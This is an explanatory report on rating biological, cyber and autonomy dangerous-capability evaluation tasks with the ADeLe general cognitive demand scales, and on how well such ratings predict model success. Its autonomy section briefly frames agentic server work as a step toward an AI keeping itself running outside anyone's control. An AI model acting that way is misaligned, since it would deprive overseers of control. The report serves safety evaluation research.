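# Rating biological, cyber and autonomy evaluation tasks on general cognitive demand scales

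## What does it mean to rate a hazardous task on general cognitive demands?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could cause serious harm by itself or help someone else cause it. AI companies, government institutes and independent evaluators run these tests on new models. A typical test is a set of tasks from one field, such as biology or computer security, and the result is usually the percentage of tasks the model passed.

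Rating a hazardous task on general cognitive demands means scoring an item from a dangerous-capability evaluation with the same rubrics used to rate ordinary benchmark questions. The rubrics come from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025). There are 18, each covering one demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences. A person or a language model can use them to rate how much of each demand a question makes, from 0 to "5 or more". The set of rubrics is called DeLeAn, for demand-level annotation. The 16,108 questions rated with it in the paper are called ADeLe, for annotated demand levels, and that name now also covers the whole method. Those questions came from ordinary benchmarks, with material such as entrance exams, chemistry problems and olympiad mathematics.

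### Three kinds of hazardous task

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers of the riskiest models to assess four kinds of risk. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, lists them as cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over autonomous models. Tests of biology, cybersecurity and autonomous operation are relevant to all of these except harmful manipulation. An item in such a test is a hazardous-domain task, though it often looks ordinary.

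Many biology tests consist of written questions about laboratory work. In an invented example, a student tries to copy a short piece of DNA from a basil leaf. The gel that displays the result has a clear band in the basil lane, but also one in the lane where the student put only water. The test-taker has to choose the most likely of four explanations, which is that stray DNA has got into one of the shared ingredients. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, as having 200 multiple-choice questions about practical troubleshooting. Evaluators care about troubleshooting because an inexperienced person with bad intentions would probably need help with it.

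Cyber tests often borrow their tasks from capture-the-flag competitions, in which players look for a "flag", a specific string of text in a vulnerable system or a file. *Beyond the Flag* (2026), a paper on such competitions in schools, lists web exploitation, cryptography, digital forensics and reverse engineering among the usual categories. In a very easy puzzle, invented here as an example, the player receives a photograph of a lighthouse and the hint that the photographer signs every picture. The flag is in the image file's description field, with each letter moved three places along the alphabet.

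In an autonomy test, the model works as an agent through a scaffold, which is the software, tools and prompts that let it run commands and read the results. For example, the model might receive the password to a rented server and a page of instructions from a village library. It must move the catalogue from an old machine, set up a nightly backup, find out why the search page keeps crashing, and leave everything running. This might take a person a day. A script then checks that the catalogue responds to a search and that the backup exists. The task is harmless, but a system that can do such work unattended has some of the skills it would need to keep itself running outside anyone's control.

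Passing a hazardous task is only one part of what makes a model dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out that a model may help design an experiment without supplying any materials. The risk a model adds can also vary greatly depending on whether a novice, a trained expert or a state programme is using it.

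### Pass rate, difficulty, demand and ability

A pass rate alone doesn't show which abilities produced it. On SecureBio's test, Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, scored 41.8%, give or take 6.7 points. The human baseline was 33.0%, the median for expert biologists who answered questions in their own areas. The model may reason well about failed experiments, recall more protocols than any one biologist does, or simply be good at multiple choice, and the scores are consistent with all three explanations. Pass rates also depend on question difficulty, so both scores would rise if SecureBio replaced fifty questions with easier ones.

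*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) uses mazes to separate performance from capability. An evaluator can measure an agent's performance as the share of mazes it solved, or its capability as the largest maze it solves reliably. The share depends on which mazes the evaluator picked. An agent that solves 80% is probably better than one that solves 50%, but if the mazes were trivial, neither is any good. The largest maze an agent solves reliably is a property of the agent, so it should stay the same when the mix of mazes changes.

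Some evaluators already sort their tasks by difficulty. For OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an in-house security expert divided more than 100 public capture-the-flag challenges into high-school, collegiate and professional levels. OpenAI has stopped reporting results on the high-school challenges because they are too easy to be informative about risk. Each task gets only one difficulty label, so a professional-level challenge could get the same label whether it is hard because it requires knowledge of an obscure file format or because it takes nine hours of patient searching.

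A demand is a property of a task that accounts for one aspect of its difficulty, like the number of digits in a sum. Zhou and colleagues mention a well-known test of whether a child understands false beliefs, in which the child has to say where Sally will look for her marble if Anne moved it while Sally was out. This test may rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A task's levels on all 18 scales make up its demand profile.

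A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, when no other demand is higher. Llama-3.1-405B, an earlier Meta model, has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences, and it answered 62% of the questions in which that demand dominated. Zhou and colleagues imagine adding 500 copies of each of the 699 level 5 questions to the test. Accuracy would drop below 40%, since nearly every question would now be hard. But the model would succeed as often as before at each level, so its ability would still be 4.3.

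Because abilities and demands share a scale, an evaluator can compare them directly. The simplest illustration from Zhou and colleagues uses four scales, with a model whose abilities are (1, 2, 4, 2) and a task whose demands are (0, 4, 1, 0). The model meets every demand except the second, where it has 2 and the task requires 4, so it is predicted to fail because of that gap. Suppose the second scale is knowledge of the natural sciences and the task is the basil question. Better reasoning would not help the model much, but a good textbook might, so an evaluator would want to retest the model with a textbook before feeling reassured by its failure.

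The illustration is simpler than real tasks, where a forecast is a probability and the scales are not always independent. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions ADeLe*, an analysis from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, notes that a large surplus on one scale can sometimes make up for a gap on another. Its example is a question that requires working out the distance between two remote villages from several documents. Someone who already knows the distance can skip the documents and the geometry.

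### The 18 scales

Eleven of the scales describe cognitive work and five describe knowledge. The other two, called "extraneous", cover things that make a task harder without requiring more thought or learning of any particular kind. A nineteenth number, unguessability, comes from the answer format rather than a rubric.

| Group | Scale | What it rates |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Attention and scan | Finding and following particular elements in a stream of information |
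| | Verbal comprehension | Understanding text and other expressions of ideas |
| | Verbal expression | Producing and articulating ideas |
| | Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Forming new concepts, generalising from examples, using analogies |
| | Identifying relevant information | Recognising what helps to solve the task |
| | Critical thinking processes | Monitoring and steering one's own lines of thought |
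| | Calibrating knowns and unknowns | Recognising the limits of one's knowledge |
| | Mind modelling and social cognition | Working out what others believe, want and will do |
| | Logical reasoning | Applying rules and procedures to premises |
| | Quantitative reasoning | Working with numbers and quantities |
| | Spatio-physical reasoning | Understanding spatial relations and physical interactions |
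| Knowledge | Applied sciences | Medicine, law, education, business, engineering except IT |
| | Customary everyday knowledge | What most people in a society pick up from daily life |
| | Formal sciences | Mathematics, logic, computer science, statistics |
| | Natural sciences | Physics, chemistry, biology, astronomy, earth sciences |
| | Social sciences | History, psychology, literature, philosophy and the like |
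| Extraneous | Atypicality | How unlikely it is that the task, or one like it, has appeared in public sources |
| | Volume | The logarithm of the time a competent human needs |
| No rubric | Unguessability | The chance, in percent, that a guess fails: 75 with four options, 100 for an open question |

The extraneous scales account for effects that would otherwise be mistaken for cognitive difficulty. If a teacher puts ten simple additions into one exercise and accepts only a perfect set of answers, the exercise becomes much harder, but no single sum requires more quantitative reasoning. The Volume scale captures this added difficulty. The Atypicality scale accounts for memorization, which can let a model pass a familiar puzzle whose solution it saw in training. Capture-the-flag challenges are vulnerable to this problem. OpenAI excluded one experimental version of its model from the collegiate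 results because it had trained that version on the collegiate challenges.

The cognitive scales are based on a taxonomy of 14 capabilities that draws on human psychology, animal cognition research, and AI. In 2021, Tolan and colleagues used it in *Measuring the Occupational Impact of AI* to mark whether a job or a benchmark needed each capability. Zhou and colleagues kept the seven that apply to language models (dropping auditory processing, for example), split some of them to make 11, and replaced the yes-or-no marks with levels. They also added the knowledge and extraneous scales.

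*Nature* published the work on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). In the *Nature* version's supplement, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026, same title as the preprint) call the cognitive group "elemental" instead of "primordial", the preprint's term. They add that evaluators may need scales beyond these 18 in safety-critical applications, for instance to measure what a model tends to do in a certain context as opposed to what it can do.

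### Two open questions and the evidence so far

The ratings may not mean the same thing on hazardous-domain tasks as on exam questions. A measure can work well where its makers tried it and fail elsewhere. Burden gives the example of an intelligence test that is sound for humans but is given to a dog, which scores nothing, in part because it cannot read. With the demand scales, the problem may be how much of the task is visible to the annotator, the language model or person that assigns the levels. The basil question is complete on the page, but the instructions for a flag puzzle or a server job may be only two sentences long, with everything hard about the task on a machine that the annotator never looks at. A 4 for logical reasoning based on those two sentences may not mean the same thing as a 4 for a law-school admission question.

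The other question is whether the ratings predict which hazardous-domain tasks a model will pass. If an annotator rated long tasks higher on every scale, the ratings would predict failures fairly well, because models fail long tasks more often, but they would explain few of those failures. Ratings can also describe the required thinking correctly and still mispredict the result, because a model may fail when its scaffold cuts it off or when it refuses to answer.

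Brief searches of preprints and the web in late 2026 found no direct evidence on either question. They turned up no study that applies the full set of rubrics to a suite of biological, cyber or autonomy tasks. Such a study may still exist, and a company could have done the work without publishing it.

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's project website, *ADeLe v1.0*, lists all 20 benchmarks in the original battery, and none is a biosecurity, cyber or agent suite. The closest material is 447 biology and 345 computer science questions from a general academic test, plus 1,723 chemistry items on tasks such as naming molecules and predicting reactions. All of this material is text, and the models answered without tools.

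*Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a blog post by one of the paper's co-authors, proposes profiling a cyber benchmark to find out whether it tests only knowledge or also the ability to plan and act on it. The current 18 scales could answer only part of that question, because the post leaves planning and execution to future work. Microsoft's research summary, *ADeLe*, lists security auditing as a possible use. In 2026, the ADeLe Team wrote that much stronger models and agents had appeared since the first version, and asked other researchers to help define newer versions.

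Other groups have applied the method, or its general idea, to related problems. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* suggests using ADeLe to decide which models count as general-purpose under the EU's AI Act, a legal question about breadth that involves no hazard testing. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the 18 scales to study propensities, the tendencies that the *Nature* supplement mentions. The closest work on prediction is *Agent psychometrics* (2026), which forecasts whether a coding agent will solve a given task. It uses different task features, including the state of the code repository and the reference solution, and these improved its estimates of a new task's difficulty compared with using the problem statement alone. This result gives some support to the worry about two-sentence instructions, though it comes from ordinary software work.

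## How does a task get a demand profile and a model an ability profile?

A demand profile comes from reading a task, and an ability profile comes from testing a model. Zhou and colleagues keep the two procedures separate, so an evaluator can rate new tasks without running any model on them, or test a new model without rating the tasks again. The evaluator combines the two profiles only to predict whether the model will pass a task.

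### From rubric to demand profile

Each of the 18 rubrics begins with a general description of the demand, then defines six levels from 0 to 5+. Each level has three example tasks, called anchors. According to Zhou and colleagues, the anchors helped both people and language models give good ratings.

Zhou and colleagues print all their rubrics in full. The one for calibrating knowns and unknowns rates how hard it is to tell whether one knows something. At level 0, this is immediately obvious. One example asks for the name of Taylor Swift's maternal grandmother. Most people can't answer but know at once that they can't, so the question rates 0 however obscure the fact is. A level 1 example asks the respondent to add two long numbers and say whether the sum is right, with credit for a correct verdict. Level 2 takes a little more thought. One example asks how to make gold from blonde hair and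 bronze, which the respondent should decline to explain.

At level 3, people may be unsure whether they know something or only think they do. In one anchor, they sort the facts in a passage about the American Civil War into those they could confirm from memory and those they would have to look up. At level 4, the distinction becomes unclear. For example, they must decide which diagnoses to rule out and which need more tests for a patient with fever, fatigue and joint pain. In a level 5+ anchor, they estimate the chance of winning a poker hand against five familiar opponents.

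GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, annotated the original battery. It received one question and one rubric at a time, reasoned in writing, and gave a whole number from 0 to 5. The 16,108 questions and 18 rubrics required 289,944 ratings. The human raters who checked a sample usually needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on a single scale. At that speed, one person would need 2,900 to 5,800 hours to rate the whole battery on all 18 scales.

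Moderation filters could interfere with the automatic rating of hazardous tasks. Zhou and colleagues discarded 0.9% of their candidate questions, all from ordinary benchmarks, because GPT-4o gave no usable rating. In some of these cases, OpenAI's moderation filters had flagged the question. Questions about pathogens or software exploits would probably trigger the filters more often, so an evaluator might need a model without such filters, or human experts with a lot of time.

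The basil question, in which a band appears in the lane that should contain only water, shows how a task gets its demand profile. A plausible rating for knowledge of the natural sciences is 4, because many people first learn to interpret such a result at university. Critical thinking might get a 3, because the test-taker has to draw an inference from an unexpected result. Identifying relevant information might get a 2, because the important detail, the water lane, isn't hard to spot. Quantitative reasoning and mind modelling get 0. A competent person would need a minute or two, which is about a 2 for volume, and the four answer options make unguessability 75. Some of these ratings are judgement calls; for example, a rater who ran gels at secondary school might give the knowledge scale a 3.

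### What a level means

Zhou and colleagues want a given level to be about equally demanding on every scale, so they use the human population as the common reference. In their definition, a task is at level *l* if at least 95% of random groups of 10^*l* people would include someone who succeeds. They specify the highest *l* for which this is true, but larger groups are more likely to include a solver, so the definition only works with the lowest.

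If a share *p* of people can do the task, the probability that nobody in a group of *n* people can do it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The success rate for each level is the smallest *p* that keeps this probability at or below 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For level 1, *n* is 10 and *p* is about 26%. The table also gives the schooling that corresponds to each level on the four academic knowledge scales.

| Level | Group size | Lowest share of people who succeed | Typical source of the knowledge |
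|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 95% | None needed |
| 1 | 10 | 26% | Elementary school |
| 2 | 100 | 3% | Middle school |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.3% | High school |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.03% | Undergraduate study |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.003% | Graduate study or beyond |

Each figure is the bottom of a range. Between 0.3% and 3% of people can do a level 3 task, for example. This fits the rougher rule that Zhou and colleagues started from, in which about one person in 10^(*l*−1) solves a level *l* question, or one in 100 at level 3. Far more than 3% of adults have finished high school, but the rule assumes that people also specialise, so only some of those with the right amount of schooling have it in the right subject.

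The tenfold steps are a rule of thumb, and human test results suggest that they don't fit every scale. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) used the rubrics to rate text-only questions from international school tests and reasoning tests. Language models then converted the test-takers' success rates into estimates for the world's population. With each level, success became about 32 times rarer for volume, 17 times for attention and 5 times for knowledge. For comprehension and expression the factor was close to 1, so success was hardly any rarer at higher levels. If these estimates are right, far fewer people can meet a level 4 demand for volume than a level 4 demand for knowledge.

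The exact factors are uncertain, though. When Romero and colleagues had the models estimate a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on one reasoning test but 12 to 16 on TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science. Nobody can check the estimates for the whole world in the same way. Many of the questions were also multiple-choice, and lucky guesses raise success rates on even the hardest of those, which may have lowered some factors. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* leaves these results out of its analysis because extrapolating to all of humanity is still too fragile. Even so, the scales differ enough that it is risky to treat a 4 on one as equivalent to a 4 on another.

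For hazardous tasks, the ceiling may be a bigger problem. In a world of eight billion people, a success rate of 0.003% means that about 240,000 people can do the task. A task that only 24 people could do would belong at level 9, but the annotator has to rate both tasks 5+. A question from a master's course in plant genetics may therefore get the same rating as an open problem that only a handful of laboratories could solve. Volume has the same limitation. Level 5 begins at 16 hours of work for a competent person, and each level stands for about ten times as long as the one before, so level 6 would start at roughly a month of full-time work and level 7 at roughly ten months. On the current scale, a long weekend's work and a year-long project both get a 5+. An evaluator needs to distinguish between such tasks to judge whether a model can replace a rare specialist or a team working for months.

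### From test results to an ability

To profile a model, the evaluator runs it on the whole battery and has two language models grade the answers as passes or failures. For models that are expensive to run, the evaluator can use a reduced set of 6,179 questions, which leaves out most questions with demands very similar to those of others.

When a model gets a question wrong, it is hard to tell which demand caused the failure. If the question rates 4 on six scales, any of those six demands could be responsible. Testing every combination of levels is infeasible, because six levels on 18 scales allow about 100 trillion combinations. Questions that make only one demand would solve the problem, but they are rare.

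Zhou and colleagues compromise by using what they call the dominant slice. To find out how a model does at level 4 on natural sciences, they keep the questions that rate 4 on that scale and no higher than 4 on any other. They keep the basil question but drop a question that rates 4 on natural sciences and 5 on logical reasoning, because a model that gets it wrong may well have failed at the reasoning. A question that rates 4 on both scales counts towards both. For Llama-3.1-405B and natural sciences, 3,785 of the 16,108 questions remain.

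This gives five success rates, one for each level from 1 to 5. There is none for level 0, because no question in the battery rates 0 on everything. Through these points Zhou and colleagues fit a logistic curve, which has the shape of a flattened S:

*P*(success at level *x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*x* − *m*)))

Here *m* is the level at which the model succeeds half the time, and *k* is the steepness of the drop. The five levels have equal weight, except that a level with fewer than 100 questions has less. The researchers add a sixth, artificial point, which they call an anchor (unrelated to the anchor examples in the rubrics). They assume that every model fails completely at level 20, and they give this point as much weight as all the real results together. The assumption itself is reasonable, because by the tenfold rule a level 20 task would be far beyond any human.

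The ability is then the area under the curve from level 0 upwards. For a model that gets nearly everything right at the lowest levels, this area is almost the same as *m*, the level where the curve crosses 50%. For weak models the two can differ. Suppose a model's curve is at 62% at level 0 and 50% at level 1, with *k* at 0.5. Then *m* is 1, but the area is about 1.9. Zhou and colleagues prefer the area partly because it can never be negative.

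Strong models have a different problem, which is that their estimates depend heavily on the artificial point. If a model still passes most level 5 questions, its curve crosses 50% somewhere between level 5 and level 20, where the battery has no questions. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that abilities above 5 are extrapolations and that the battery contains very few good questions at 5+. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* covers 21 models and finds that at least one has passed 5 on every dimension it examined. In effect, the most capable models, which dangerous-capability evaluations are mostly about, are rated on how reliably they answer questions well below their limits.

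### Why other models don't affect the result

Educational testers usually estimate ability with item response theory, a family of statistical models fitted to a table of who passed which question. In the simplest version, the chance of a pass depends on the test-taker's ability minus the question's difficulty, and the method estimates both at once. A question counts as difficult because the people in the table tended to fail it, so replacing half of them with stronger test-takers may shift all the estimates. The standard method also can't predict the result on a question that nobody in the table has tried.

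Each question gets its levels on the demand scales before any model attempts it. A model's ability then depends on those levels and its own passes and failures. If an evaluator tests a hundred newer models next year, Llama-3.1-405B will still have an ability of 4.3. This is an advantage because the set of models being tested changes every few months. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that population-based methods suit humans better than AI models because the human population is stable. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the instability among AI models with two statistical studies of language models' underlying abilities, a few months apart. One found three factors and the other found only one.

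A model's ability doesn't depend on which other models are tested, but it can depend on which questions are in the battery. Adding copies of existing questions at one level leaves the ability unchanged, but adding questions with a different mix of demands may change it. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* compares a question that rates 5 for quantitative and logical reasoning and no more than 2 on everything else with a question that rates 5 on every scale. Almost any model will do worse on the second, yet both count in the same way towards the reasoning ability, so a battery full of questions like the second would make every model look worse at reasoning. Zhou and colleagues accept that their slices depend on how the demands correlate in the battery, and that the results may be less accurate when questions mix many demands.

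Ability profiles can also be wrong for models with uneven abilities. The same analysis imagines a model with an ability of 6 in formal sciences and 1 in natural sciences, which fails a question with demands of 4 and 3 on those scales. The model almost certainly failed because it lacked natural-science knowledge. But the question's formal-science demand is higher, so the failure lowers the model's formal-science score and doesn't affect its natural-science score. Specialised training could produce profiles this uneven, for instance in a coding model that knows little biology.

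### Two ways to predict a pass

Comparing abilities directly with demands can also help predict how a change in ability would affect a model's results. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a small DeepSeek model with an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, has a demand of only 2, so the model should do well. Its results would hardly change if its ability dropped to 3, but would become much worse if its ability dropped to 1.

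To estimate the probability that a model will pass a task, the researchers mainly use a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts tasks with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the demand for natural sciences is above 3, and outputs a success rate. The forest averages these rates. Each forest is trained on a single model's passes and failures, and its inputs are a task's 18 demand levels and its unguessability. Training and testing a forest takes about four seconds per model on a laptop.

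The forest doesn't use the model's ability profile. It learns directly how the model's results vary with the demands, so accurate forecasts are evidence that the demand levels are informative, but they don't confirm that the 18 abilities are right. If a new task has an unfamiliar combination of demands, the forest bases its forecast on whichever training tasks fall into the same branches. For example, it would receive a year-long project in an obscure specialty as a set of 5s and base its forecast on the hardest exam questions.

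The second method is a formula, which needs no training once the abilities are known. For each scale it takes the margin, the model's ability *a* minus the task's demand *d*, and turns it into a probability with the standard logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)). A margin of 0 gives 0.5, a margin of +3 gives 0.95, and a margin of −2 gives 0.12. Unguessability (UG) supplies a nineteenth value, *g* = (100 − UG) / 100, which is 0.25 for a question with four options and 0 for an open one. The forecast *S* is a generalised mean of the 19 values:

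*S* = [ (σ(*a*₁ − *d*₁)^*r* + … + σ(*a*₁₈ − *d*₁₈)^*r* + *g*^*r*) / 19 ]^(1/*r*)

The number *r* controls how much the low values count. At *r* = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As *r* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which a single very low value can pull down sharply. Zhou and colleagues tried both, along with *r* = 0.25, which separated successes from failures best of the three.

### The guessing term and the bottleneck

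If a model has a margin of +3 on 14 scales, 0 on three and −2 on one for an open-ended task, the 18 probabilities add up to 14 × 0.953 + 3 × 0.5 + 0.119, or about 14.96. The guessing term adds 0, and dividing by 19 gives an arithmetic mean of 0.79. The table shows how the forecast changes with *r* and with the answer format.

| Case | Arithmetic mean | *r* = 0.25 | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
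| The task as described, open-ended | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Same margins, four answer options | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Same margins, guessing term left out | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Open-ended, unlimited ability on every scale | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0 |

The zeros in the last column come entirely from the guessing term. A geometric mean multiplies its values together, so one zero makes the forecast zero, even for a model with unlimited ability. At *r* = 0.25 the effect is milder but still odd, because such a model gets only an 81% chance on any open-ended task.

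The supplement's description of the formula includes no adjustment for this. The code that Zhou and colleagues released may have one, such as replacing the zero with a small number, and anyone using the formula on open-ended tasks should check. The choice of number would affect the result. The geometric mean for the task above is 0.61 with 0.01 in place of the zero, and 0.48 with 0.0001. The published results suggest that there is a problem. For OpenAI's o1, a strong model that passed 84% of the questions, the average gap between forecast and result is 0.04 with the arithmetic mean and 0.31 with the geometric mean. Forecasts that are far too low on open questions would produce a gap like that.

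Guessing should raise the chance of success only when there are options to choose from. One version of item response theory treats the guess rate *g* as a floor, which would also work here. The forecast would be *g* + (1 − *g*) × *S*, with *S* calculated from the 18 scales alone. At *r* = 0.25, the forecast for the worked task would then be 0.78 in its open form and 0.84 with four options. For a model with unlimited ability, it would be 1.

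This repair doesn't address the margin of −2. On that scale alone, the model has a 12% chance of success. If the task can't be done without the missing ability, the overall chance is at most about 12%, yet every nonzero forecast in the table is above 60%. The forecasts are too high because they average across scales. A scale that the task hardly uses still contributes a value close to 1, so with 17 other scales in the mean, a gap large enough to cause failure barely lowers it. Even if a model had no chance on one scale and a margin of +3 on the rest, the forecast for an open-ended task at *r* = 0.25 would be 0.61.

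The formula doesn't reproduce the reasoning about GSM8K either. Cutting the DeepSeek model's quantitative ability from 4.5 to 1 should ruin its results on school word problems. The cut reduces the probability on the quantitative scale from 0.92 to 0.27, but the forecast for the whole task drops by only about 3 percentage points with the arithmetic mean, and by 4 or 5 at *r* = 0.25.

Many hazardous-domain tasks are open-ended and also have a bottleneck. The lighthouse puzzle has no options to choose from, and a player who finds the scrambled text but doesn't think of shifting the letters will never get the flag, however well they do everything else. The formula would overestimate such a player's chance of success and, because of the guessing term, underestimate that of a very strong model that solves the puzzle every time. There is no reason to expect these opposite errors to cancel out on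 any particular task.

A negative *r* would bring the forecast closer to the lowest of the values, which suits a bottleneck. The guessing term would first have to be removed, or every open-ended task would get a zero again. A negative *r* would also rule out compensation, which some tasks allow, like the question about the distance between two villages. Zhou and colleagues report no results for negative values, and suspect that they would put too much weight on one or two scales. A random forest doesn't require this choice in advance, since it can learn from the data that a particular gap is enough to cause failure. To learn this, it needs enough training tasks that are demanding on one scale and easy on the others, and Zhou and colleagues expect that adding more of them to the battery would improve its forecasts.

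## How well do the scales work on the benchmarks they were built for?

Zhou and colleagues tested the scales with 15 language models on 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks. Six of the models are OpenAI's, ranging from Babbage-002, which answered 10% of the questions correctly, to o1, which answered 84% correctly. Five are Meta's Llama models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The other four are small models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model, R1. Those four, o1 and o1-mini are all reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

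The researchers chose benchmarks that suited automatic grading. Every question had an objectively right answer, and multiple-choice questions had at least four options. Tasks that require long answers or allow several good ones did not qualify, so the results don't cover tasks such as writing a research plan. The researchers also left out benchmarks on which models at GPT-4's level already scored 75% or more, to avoid having too many easy questions.

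### Agreement on the levels

Five of the paper's authors checked the ratings by hand. They took 50 questions for each scale, 900 in all, and three of them rated each question independently. They met to discuss every question on which their ratings differed by two or more levels, and settled the rest by majority vote.

Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with an index that compares the spread of the ratings with the spread that random ratings would have. Perfect agreement gives 1, and researchers usually regard 0.7 as good enough. Before the meeting, agreement among the authors averaged 0.83, with a low of 0.70 for knowledge of the social sciences. Agreement between the consensus they reached afterwards and GPT-4o's ratings averaged 0.86, with a low of 0.75 for knowledge of the applied sciences.

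The index is fairly lenient, though. With the usual formula for a six-level scale, two raters who differ by one level on every question still get 0.83. One level is a tenfold difference in how many people can do the task, by the rule of thumb behind the scales. The ratings are probably good enough to separate easy questions from hard ones, but another careful rater might well give a 3 or a 5 where GPT-4o gave a 4. The human raters also knew the rubrics better than outsiders would, and even they attributed some disagreements to questions beyond their expertise. Specialist questions about virology or software exploits would probably cause more such disagreements.

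Zhou and colleagues found several questions that GPT-4o had overrated by two or more levels compared with the human ratings, but none that it had underrated by as much. One of the overrated questions was "What are the results of fertilization?" GPT-4o gave it 4 for knowledge of the applied sciences, while the humans gave it 0, presumably because biology belongs to the natural sciences.

Other models can also do the rating. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, agreed with the human consensus at 0.83 on average. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B was less reliable, with agreement as low as 0.54 for knowledge of the formal sciences. Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-4o re-rate 200 multiple-choice questions after shuffling the answer options, and the new ratings agreed with the old ones at 0.92. This was a mild test because the content of each question stayed the same. Removing half of the task description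 would be a harder test, and closer to the situation of an annotator who sees two sentences of instructions for a capture-the-flag puzzle.

### Predicting success

Consistent ratings are of little use if they are unrelated to which questions models fail. To test whether they are related, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest for each model to predict its success from the demand levels, and evaluated the forecasts with two measures. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model passed had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen question it failed. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed success rates. If a model passes 65% of the questions for which the forecast was 70%, the gap for those questions is 0.05.

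The researchers ran three tests of increasing difficulty. In the first, called in-distribution, they trained the forest on nine tenths of the questions and tested its forecasts on the rest, so the training data usually included similar questions from the same benchmark. In the second, they held back whole tasks from training, and in the third, they held back whole benchmarks. A hazardous test suite would differ from the training data at least as much as a held-back benchmark does.

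They compared the forest with two predictors that work from the text of the question. One is another random forest, which uses word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other is a copy of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned to predict success, which took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model. The table shows the AUROC, with the calibration error in brackets. Both are averages that give more weight to more accurate models, so o1 has about eight times the weight of Babbage-002.

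| Predictor | In distribution | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.75 (0.04) |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.11) |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.12) |

On familiar benchmarks, the fine-tuned model separates passes from failures as well as the demand levels do, but the demand levels do better on unfamiliar material and are better calibrated on both. The forest that uses word embeddings does worse than guessing on unseen benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.40 for GPT-4o. It probably learned which topics and phrasings went with failure in the training benchmarks, which led to wrong predictions on the unseen ones.

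The choice of annotator made little difference to the forecasts. On unseen benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.74 with DeepSeek-V3's ratings and 0.71 with Llama-3.1-8B's. An evaluator whose usual annotator refuses to rate hazardous items could therefore switch to an open model without losing much accuracy, at least on questions like these. The formula that compares abilities with demands reached an AUROC of 0.76 with its best setting, but its calibration error was 0.11. The 0.76 isn't comparable with the results for unseen benchmarks because the abilities the formula used came from the same battery.

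### Weaker forecasts for reasoning models

The average for unseen benchmarks combines two groups of models with quite different results. Zhou and colleagues' predictions were still fairly accurate for the larger models that don't use a chain of thought, but lost much more accuracy for reasoning models.

| Model | Questions passed | AUROC in distribution | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
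| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 68% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 77% | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 84% | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek's 32B model (reasoning) | 75% | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek's 7B model (reasoning) | 56% | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

The forecasts for o1 were still right on average, with a calibration error of 0.015 on unseen benchmarks. An evaluator could have used them to estimate o1's overall pass rate, but they were much less helpful for identifying which questions it would fail.

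Zhou and colleagues offer two explanations for the weaker forecasts on unseen benchmarks. The 20 benchmarks cover only some of the possible combinations of demands, and they contain too few questions that are hard enough for the best models. Neither fully explains the gap between the groups of models. Poor coverage should affect every model. A shortage of hard questions could explain the result for o1, which fails few questions, but DeepSeek's 7B model failed 44% and its AUROC still dropped from 0.81 to 0.68. The failures of reasoning models may depend on something the scales don't measure, such as whether a long chain of thought goes wrong. More results of the same kind may not help much. When Zhou and colleagues trained a single forest on the results of all 15 models, with 15 times as much data, it did no better on unseen benchmarks than the separate forests.

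Most leading models in 2026 are reasoning models, so for forecasting their results on an unfamiliar test, an AUROC of about 0.7 is a more realistic starting point than the headline figure of 0.84.

### Do the cognitive scales earn their place?

A random forest could make good predictions without capturing much about cognition, because a question that is long, unusual and open-ended is probably hard whatever kind of thinking it requires. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with some of the inputs removed and tried other ways of describing a question.

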